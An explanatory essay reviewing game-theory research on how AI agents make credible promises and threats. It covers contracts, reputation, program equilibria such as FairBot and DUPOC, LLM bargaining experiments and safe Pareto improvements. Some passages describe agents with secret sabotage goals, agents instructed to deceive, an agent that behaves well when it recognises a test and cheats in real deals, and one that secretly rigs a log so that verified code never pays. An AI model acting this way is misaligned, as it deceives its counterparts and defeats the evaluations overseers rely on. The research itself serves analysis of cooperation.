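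Average payoffs under contracts were high, but some deals were lopsided. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A contract can transfer points between players as well as discourage defection, and the researchers found Claude sometimes "overly nice".

### Why equal theory gave unequal results

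Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation. If all players prefer an outcome to the same Nash equilibrium of the original game, they can obtain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. The same is true of repetition and the fuller kind of reputation if another round is likely enough.

But the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. If B always defects, A can do no better than defect, and if B will reject any contract, A can't bring one into force alone. The agents still have to find the better equilibrium, and some arrangements make this easier. Once a contract is in force, A can ignore what B might do. Under repetition, A has to expect B to cooperate at first and to retaliate if cheated, and under reputation it has to expect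 the same of strangers.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other arrangements. The models other than Gemini also defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma under reputation, so their later partners had bad records to react to.

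The Trust Game is an understandable exception, because agents had to write their own contracts and this game was hard to write for, while repetition did not require them to design anything. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with only 50% to 67% for the other models' proposals.

The reputation results also suggest that the models were not reasoning as the theory assumes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs run from 1 for universal defection to 2 for full cooperation, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 80% and then 90% lowered average payoffs under the simpler kind of reputation from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32, although it should have made cooperation more attractive. The fuller history, which is needed in theory to tell punishers from cheats, generally did more harm than good. Under reputation, models even cooperated less with partners who had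 cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so an agent gains little from a good reputation with such partners.

### Knowing whom to trust

Perhaps the models could judge one another well enough but did not use those judgments. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a different setting. Five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the other agents rated their trust in each participant, and only these ratings carried over to the next.

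By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But having the scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Every negotiation had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur.

In the typical failure, an honest agent proposed a deal that all the honest agents could accept, but one of them voted against it in the hope of better terms. The saboteur also voted against it, and the two rejections defeated the deal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations in the main version of the experiment. The honest agent that rejected the deal usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive.

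Explicit instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting helped Grok 4.1 Fast a great deal. In the version with only one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to as much as 68.5%. To test whether the instructions helped only by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. The instructed agents' agreement rate was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than that of the uninstructed agents with the same scores. Random scores did not reproduce the benefit. Gemini formed more accurate scores than Grok but gained less from the instructions because it often ignored its trust scores when voting.

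The saboteur in this study obstructed deals rather than breaking promises, so the result applies to reputation only by analogy. Still, it highlights the theory's assumption that B will change its behaviour after reading A's record. A good record protects A only if B does so.

### Contracts that agents write for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a small board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each agent has chips of mainly one colour, so they may need to supply chips for each other's moves. When agents only promised to supply chips, they broke 32% of those promises on average, though the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

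The researchers then let the agents negotiate contracts before setting out. Some contracts became code that transferred the chips automatically. Others stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with one in ordinary language.

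The judge was accurate, so poor enforcement does not explain the last figure. On average, both kinds of contract covered fewer squares than the agents needed, so the agents had to arrange the rest as they went. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these extra deals, and often rejected them on the grounds that they already had a contract. An enforceable promise can therefore do harm if an agent overestimates what it covers.

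Contracts did not end hard bargaining either. On some boards, one agent could finish alone while the other needed help. When the contract let agents share the 20 points each earned for finishing, a stronger agent that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average of 7.4 more points than it gave away. In Schelling's terms, these offers are closer to warnings than to threats, since the stronger agent would lose little by walking away.

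### Why reputation also supports threats

Contracts work better for promises than for threats. B will gladly sign a contract that holds A to a promise, but not one that fines A for failing to carry out a threat to switch off the pump, and courts rarely enforce threats. However, a program that releases deposits automatically will enforce any terms its author can express in code, including threats.

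Reputation needs neither B's consent nor an enforcer. Reinhard Selten's chain-store problem, posed in 1978, concerns whether reputation can support threats. A chain store faces a possible rival in each of many towns in turn. If a rival enters, the store can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. In the last town the store has no later rival to impress, so it would share, and the rival therefore enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights. Selten found this implausible, because rivals who had watched several price wars would surely hesitate.

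In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the problem by allowing a small chance that the store is "tough" and always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, so that later rivals think it is tough.

In the pump game, this takes little suspicion. Suppose A shares pumps with two neighbours, who decide in turn whether to stop paying. Both think there is a 20% chance that A always carries out its threats. A neighbour gets 2 by paying. Stopping gets it 3 if A leaves the pump on and 0 if A switches it off, so it should pay only if it thinks A is at least one-third likely to switch it off. If the second neighbour were the only one, it would stop.

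The first neighbour's position is different, because even an ordinary A might flood its cellar to frighten the second. A loses 1 by doing so, but gets 2 more from a second neighbour who keeps paying than from one who stops. In equilibrium, if the first neighbour stops paying, an ordinary A switches off its pump half the time. After a flood, the second neighbour's estimate that A is tough rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it may well pay. The first neighbour keeps paying because it would face a 60% chance of a flood if it stopped.

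The first neighbour pays if it thinks A is likely enough to be tough, and each extra neighbour divides the required probability by three. With ten neighbours, a 1 in 59,049 chance is enough. Reputation can support A's promise over the harvest in the same way, since B should help if it thinks A is at least one-third likely to return the help.

Every time a deal goes through, A shows that it keeps its promises. It can show that it carries out its threats only when someone defies it, and it loses something each time it does. A neighbour who gives in doesn't learn whether A would have carried out the threat.

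Outside information can weaken a reputation based on bluffing. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public news about the store's true type after each round. An ordinary store's reputation for toughness then tends to wear away, so it is less worthwhile to build. If the news is not too informative, a long enough series of rivals still produces full deterrence. But Dilmé and Kolb prove that if fighting costs more than a certain amount, full deterrence fails however many rivals remain and however patient the store is.

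For AI agents, such news might come from published tests of a model or from how it has treated other users. Testing would expose an ordinary agent that only pretends to be ruthless. It would also help an agent that carries out every threat, because its victims would have more reason to believe its threats. None of the experiments with language models described here tests whether an agent would accept losses to build such a reputation.

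### Enforcement that is free, perfect and trusted

In CoopEval, contract payments arrive automatically and cost nothing to collect, the mediator always follows its published rule, and the records contain no errors. The Prisoner's Dilemma results depend on each of these assumptions. A contract raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so a fee of more than 1 each would make it worthless. If the enforcer collects only half the payments due, the payment has to be more than 2 instead of more than 1. If a corrupt mediator would cooperate for A while defecting for B, A would get 0. A can get 1 by staying out, so it should delegate only if it thinks the mediator is more likely honest than not.

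*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) drops the assumption that commitments are free. In one simulation, 15 depositors decide whether to withdraw their money from a bank that can survive only if enough of them stay. When depositors had no way to commit, 77% of the simulated banks failed, compared with 26% when they could form coalitions whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice.

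The bank could instead pay depositors to stay, but owing them that money weakened its finances. Across this and two similar simulations, paying for commitments left the paying party no better off than having no commitments, although the other participants gained. Unpaid agreements and coalitions attracted about twice as many early commitments and left the same party much better off. However, the simulation enforced every commitment perfectly, and Fu and colleagues did not let participants falsify what they disclosed.

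Agents already in use have much less to rely on. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that the protocol standardises how agents exchange messages but does not guarantee that what they negotiate is efficient or safe from manipulation. Two agents that agree on a harvest swap over such a protocol still need to find their own escrow account, court or record of past dealings.

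## Commitments that other agents can read and verify

Software agents without a court or an escrow account can still show each other the code that will make their decisions. If agent A promises to return agent B's help, and B can read the program that will decide whether A does so, B can check the promise without a deposit or a record of A's past conduct. Game theorists study this with games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

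### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma by each giving a program to a computer that runs both. Each submits this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

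The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects. A then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so A has no reason to switch. The same is true for B. The players cooperate in a single round, with no fines or later dealings.

Tennenholtz's program makes "I will cooperate if you will" precise, which is hard because commitments that depend on each other's actions can contradict each other or leave the outcome open. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players instead each commit to copying the other's move, more than one outcome fits, since they could both cooperate or both defect. Tennenholtz's program avoids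 both problems because it responds to the other program's text, which doesn't change, rather than its action.

It is also extremely fragile. If A's programmer adds a space or uses another programming language, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the list would cover only programs that someone had thought of beforehand.

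A's program could instead simulate B's program to predict its move. But if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a remedy in which each program acts without simulating the other in a small share of cases. Suppose each cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. Every chain of simulations then eventually ends in an outright cooperation, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would earn an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against this one, well below the 2 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

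### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues' own solution is a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious. A's program cooperates only if it can prove that B's will, which depends on whether B's can prove that A's will, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a similar question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

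The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument for two FairBots then goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose P has a proof. That proof establishes that B's program cooperates, so A's program will find what it is looking for and cooperate. B's program will cooperate for the same reason.
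3. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem in step 4 holds in this case, using a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S, it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs will find that proof and cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what S states. S therefore has a proof, and the programs cooperate.

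The same reasoning doesn't make FairBots defect, because a FairBot doesn't act on a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot, because a proof of defection now triggers defection.

FairBot can search for a proof forever, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues therefore study a version called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. They use a bounded form of Löb's theorem to show that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists the required limit as an open problem. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search.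 The designers could supply the proof in advance, so each program would only have to check it.

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a fault and correct it in PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. An agent that may meet PrudentBot therefore has to show both that it would cooperate and that it would punish defection.

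An agent's code also has to be easy to analyse. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC defects against "spaghetti code" if it can't prove within its search limit that the code will cooperate, even if the code would have cooperated. This gives designers a reason to write agents whose code others can read.

### Many stable outcomes, including extorted ones

Tennenholtz showed that programs can support a wide range of outcomes in any game, and Kalai and colleagues extended the range in their commitment folk theorem. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for results of this kind, after a well-known one about repeated games.) For any two-player game, they construct a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions:

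- The players could reach it by some combination of actions, if necessary with the help of a shared random draw.
- It gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the other did its worst.

Nobody has to make a commitment, since each player can still choose an action in private. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple facing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can act alone, hire a tough lawyer who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate.

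For the four games used here, treating a complete plan of play as a single choice, the theorem gives the following results.

| Game | Least A must get | Least B must get | Some stable outcomes (A's payoff first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 2 and 2, or 2.4 and 1.2 |
| Promise game | 0 | 0 | 2 and 2, or 2.6 and 0.2 |
| Threat game | 1 | 2 | 3 and 2, or 1 and 3 |
| Demand game | 40 | 40 | 60 and 40, 40 and 60, or 50 each on average |

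The even split in the demand game comes from a shared coin toss that decides who demands 60. Both players average more this way than the 40 they get when they choose at random independently.

The lopsided outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma works like a threat. A's program cooperates 60% of the time if B submits a particular program that always cooperates with it, and always defects if B submits anything else. B gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by going along and 1 by refusing, so it goes along. A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two players can each fight or back down. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one backs down, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. Conditional commitments can sustain average payoffs of 8 and 2, with one player backing down four times out of five and the other backing down the remaining time. The player who backs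 down more often gets only what it would have got if both had fought.

Tennenholtz's general program punishes as severely as possible anyone who departs from the agreed plan, however much this harms the punisher. If A is human, B could ignore A's threat to switch off the pump. But if a program that nobody can stop controls the switch, A's later preferences don't matter, and B pays. Such a program would also keep A's promise to return B's help, whatever A later prefers. Readable code therefore removes the asymmetry that Gauthier found between promises and threats, because nobody reconsiders either when the time comes.

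Conditional commitments can also hurt third parties, such as buyers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a shop's offer to match any competitor's price is a conditional commitment. If all the sellers make this offer, each does best by charging the monopoly price, because undercutting the others wins no customers.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove that programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of randomness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information. In its model, players can commit to reveal that information only if the other side's commitment is of the right kind, which allows some efficient deals that they couldn't reach with unconditional revelation alone.

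### How much an agent needs to see

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks them in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The project confirmed that two copies of DUPOC cooperate and found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that actually defects against everyone.

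Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets the program with the opposite default. The two programs are identical except that the words "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, and they prove that two such programs must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and exploit the other program, which cooperates by default.

Of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, 69 now have a proven outcome. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search will fail, and such proofs may be too long to find. The same problem can arise with any commitment of the form "I will cooperate unless I find something wrong", because the other party may have to prove that the search will find nothing before relying on it.

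Duclaux and colleagues then drop the assumption that each program sees all of the other's code. Instead, each program receives a set of probabilities for which of eight known programs it is facing. It cooperates if the chance of facing one it would cooperate with reaches a minimum, which the researchers call the program's caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Narrowing eight equally likely programs down to two would count as about 0.67.

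| Caution | Lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

These figures apply when the information is based on how the programs behave. When it was based on how similar their code looked, programs with a caution of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07, but programs that required certainty still needed full transparency.

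The change at each threshold was abrupt. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. With a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every transparency level, so transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

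The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and to payoffs slightly different from the ones used here. They also depend on an assumption about the unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

A theorem in the same paper is more general. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player likes. Then, if neither player randomises over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without programs, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Knowing a great deal about A's code would not help B if A could change the part that determines its action without B noticing. Testing A has the same weakness, because if A can tell a test from a real deal, it can behave well in every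 test and still keep its week when the harvest comes.

### Language models that write and read programs

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, and experts designed them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write strategic code themselves. They first showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

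OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. So it was following the code's logic, not just recognising a label such as "Tit for Tat". All the models did worse on programs that made random choices.

That would often be accurate enough for B in the promise game. Suppose only one agent in ten submits a program that returns help, and B judges both kinds of program correctly 88% of the time. If B judges A's program to be cooperative, the chance that it is cooperative is 0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 45%. B needs only a one-in-three chance, so it should help. However, nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader, and an agent that wanted to cheat B would try to.

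Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and each program could read its current opponent's code while running.

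The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round, and later ones relied mainly on how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each program played ten moves against its opponent, so tit for tat could support cooperation without any code-reading. The experiment shows that models can write competent strategies and respond to one another's code, but it is weak evidence that readable code made them cooperate.

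Cooperative agents did not always win out either. In simulations of long-run competition between the three kinds of agent, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. A single-round version, with programs that can't respond to past moves, would be a better test of whether models can use readable commitments.

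### From reading intentions to reading rules

The scanner in Kavka's toxin puzzle detects Nora's intention at midnight, but she doesn't decide whether to drink until the next afternoon. Suppose instead that a program will control her arm in the afternoon, and that the billionaire reads the program at midnight. If it contains the rule "drink at three o'clock", and nobody can change it, Nora will drink. The billionaire can predict this without asking whether she will have a reason to drink, because the rule he has read will produce the act.

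Likewise, B can help A with the harvest if it has read a program that will send A's harvester to B's field once B has helped. A's only choice is which program to submit. B will refuse to help if it reads a program that doesn't return the help, so A does best to submit one that does, even if A would break a promise whenever doing so benefited it.

This solution works only if nobody can replace the program after B has read it, since anyone who could would have the same freedom as Nora. The program must also contain the decision itself. If its only instruction is "consider the situation and do what is best", B learns from the code that A will deliberate, but not what A will conclude. B must then predict A's reasoning, as it did when A was a farmer.

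### Unreadable agents and false fronts

Most current AI agents fail the second condition. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and B could have a complete copy of A's weights and still be unable to tell whether A would return B's help. B could easily check whether two models are identical, but it would learn little from this unless it also knew how the model treats its own copies.

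Leskelä suspects that AI systems may be worse than people at understanding one another, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to reading each other, whereas AI systems may come from very different kinds of training. She is also doubtful about dividing an agent into small, readable modules, because an agent could use trustworthy modules in underhanded ways. But she thinks advanced systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, if this helped them trade. In that case, early AI systems would be poor at making commitments, but later ones would be much better.

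Even if nobody can read a model, it can still write a short program that other agents can read, as Kimi K2 did, and let that program make the decision. This works for a harvest swap or a payment, where a few lines of code can state the whole commitment. It works less well for a promise to give honest advice, because only the model itself could carry that out.

B also needs to know that the program it read is the one that will run. Tennenholtz assumes a computer that reads and runs both programs. Without one, A could show B a cooperative program and run another. Let *q* be the chance that A runs the code it shows, and suppose A will cheat if it runs anything else. In the promise game, B should again help if *q* is above one third. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the program A shows would defect against a defector, B gets 2*q* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate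 if *q* is above one half.

Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, and B can compare this with the code it has read. B then has to trust the maker of the processor instead of A. If A is a language model, the signature would show which weights it was running, but not what those weights would make it do.

Leskelä points out that an agent could mislead others even with genuine code, by secretly changing something in its environment before becoming fully transparent. For example, A's program might contain the rule "if the log shows that B has helped, send the harvester", and A might have arranged beforehand for the log to stay blank. B could read every line of the program, confirm that it was the one running, and still never be repaid for its week of help. To rule this out, B would have to inspect everything the program depends on, including the log, the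 harvester and anyone else who can interfere with them.

### Arbiters and networks of trust

If A and B can't inspect each other, a third party may be able to do it for them. Leskelä suggests that several AI systems could jointly build the highly capable examiner she considers, so that none of them could secretly bias it. The examiner would not punish anyone, so systems that would never submit to a common ruler might accept it.

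The arbiter would probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to keep growing as the agents it judged became more capable, and those agents would have to pay for the growth out of their gains from better deals. Leskelä thinks the cost might be bearable if the arbiter were needed only until the agents had made most of their valuable commitments.

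An easier option is to use trust that already exists. Suppose A and a third agent, C, share many components and can understand each other, while C and B have a long history together. A and B cannot judge each other, but C can vouch for each to the other. Leskelä suggests that larger networks could form in this way, and that agents could trade evaluations as a service. Cooperative game theory has methods for sharing gains that give more to players who connect others.

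Long chains would be unreliable, however. If each link is sound 80% of the time, independently of the others, and one bad link makes the assurance worthless, a chain of four links holds 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which is still enough for B to help with the harvest. A chain of five holds 32.8% of the time, just below the one third that B needs. The links may also fail together, for example if every agent in the chain runs on the same flawed model.

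Researchers are now working on more practical tools. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, has a programme called Scaling Trust that aims to let AI agents verify one another and coordinate securely. These tools seem most likely to work first for narrow claims, such as which program is running or whether a payment has gone through, because checking them doesn't require understanding a model's intentions.

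### When the other party supplies the evidence

An AI agent may also have to check someone else's commitment, which is hard because it often sees only what others put into its context. Suppose B tells A that it has harvested A's field and sends a photograph and a receipt. If B would have sent the same photograph and receipt without doing the work, they are not evidence that it did the work. If, before seeing them, A thought there was a 40% chance that B had harvested the field, it should still think so afterwards.

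A farm agent can usually look for evidence elsewhere, for example by sending its own drone over the field. An AI that makes a deal with the company that trained it may have no such option. The company might promise to keep a copy of the model in return for honest answers about its faults. But the company writes the text the model reads, can edit its memory, and can try different versions of the offer on many copies until one works. The model could be shown the company's internal rules, or even the code that carries out the promise, but these would reach it through channels the company controls.

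A signature from an independent auditor would help only if the model could recognise a genuine one, and the company also controls the training that would teach it to do so. Outsiders are better able than the model to check whether the company has kept its earlier promises, and they can criticise it publicly if it hasn't. This gives the company a reason to keep its word even though the model can't verify its promises. The model could rely on this only if it knew about the outsiders and believed they were watching.

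## Conflicting commitments and how agents can limit the damage

In the demand game, an agent that visibly binds itself to demand 60 leaves the other a choice between 40 and 10. If both agents can bind themselves, both may do so. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), the research plan of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they get 10 each out of a possible 100.

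This can happen even if neither agent is reckless. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B has already locked in 60. A's expected payoff is 60(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 60 − 50*q*, if it locks in 60, and 40 if it demands 40. A should therefore lock in 60 whenever *q* is below 0.4. If each agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has locked in 60, each expects 45 from locking in, so both do it and get only 10 each.

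Being able to inspect one another's code may not prevent this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments, but can also make aggressive ones more credible and therefore more attractive.

### The race to commit first

Before committing, A could check whether B has already committed. If B has not, A locks in 60, and B has to settle for 40. But if B locks in 60 while A is still checking, A has to settle for 40. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem. Each agent wants to commit first, so it may commit before thinking carefully about what it is committing to.

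Learning about another agent's commitment can be a disadvantage. B gains by locking in 60 only if A finds out and gives way, just as the driver who throws out the steering wheel needs the other driver to see it. An agent that others know to be inattentive is therefore harder to pressure in this way. But if both agents stop paying attention for this reason, neither will notice when the other has committed.

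The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda models the decision to commit to a threat as a game of chicken in its own right.

### Commitments that give way

An obvious remedy is for A to commit to 60 unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment, in which case A drops to 40. DiGiovanni considers this and doubts that it would work, because an agent that sees A will back down can exploit this by making a high demand. Suppose that two agents with revocable commitments both back down when they conflict. The payoffs are then:

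| | B's commitment is firm | B's commitment is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| **A's commitment is firm** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **A's commitment is revocable** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

These are the payoffs of the original demand game. A and B now have to decide who will be firm instead of who will demand 60, and they can end up in the same conflict if both choose to be firm.

The problem remains even when each agent can read the other's program. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for their owners to meet. The first owner values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second owner has the reverse preferences. Both value slot 3 at 1 and not meeting at 0. Each assistant thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on its own owner's favorite slot but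 yields to a program that never yields. The best reply to such a program is one that never yields, so both assistants submit one and the owners don't meet.

Bratman asked how readily a person should reconsider a plan. The question is harder for A because B can respond to the answer. Suppose A stands by its demand 40% of the time when it finds that B has locked in 60. B then expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 from locking in 60, which is no more than it would get by demanding 40. B would gain by demanding 60 if A backed down any more often, but the more often A stands firm, the more often it collides with a B that has locked in 60 anyway. Even at 40%, A expects only 28 against such an opponent, compared with 40 if it always backed down.

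The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more careful commitment, in which A carries out its threat only if B refuses a particular split. Each player expects 40 from the demand game's mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random, so both would do better with an even split of 50 each, or with a split of 45 and 55. The agenda describes the method as brittle because the agents may use different rules for choosing a split. A may also refuse 50 because it expects B to give way and leave it with 60. If B expects the same of A, the 100 units available can't satisfy both.

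### Improvements that don't require a forecast

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A and B can't agree on whether an even split is one, because they disagree about what would happen without it. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement by changing how agents bargain so that every party is at least as well off as they would have been without the change, whatever their original strategies were.

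*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other country. Both representatives will raise an army, because a country without one can be invaded. If both demand the desert, there is a war. The parliaments trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict what they will do.

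The parliaments can agree to give their representatives new instructions that forbid them to raise armies and require them to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were as bad as a war.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | What the new instructions tell them it is worth | What it is really worth without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
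| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3; otherwise, nothing changes. The parliaments don't have to agree on how likely war was, or on who would have got the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions for this. The representatives must never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for careful negotiators, though a representative who knows the −3 is only an instruction might take it less seriously than a real war.

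Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other parliament giving the same ones. Otherwise, one country could raise an army and invade the other. Programs that can read each other's code can make such conditional commitments, as in a program equilibrium.

In some games, only one side needs to give new instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, and to choose between projects the same way it would have if it were stealing under tight control. The second robot can then safely relax its controls, and both owners gain.

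### Surrogate goals

The idea began as a way to deal with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" the next year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal as a "honeypot" for anyone who wants to threaten it.

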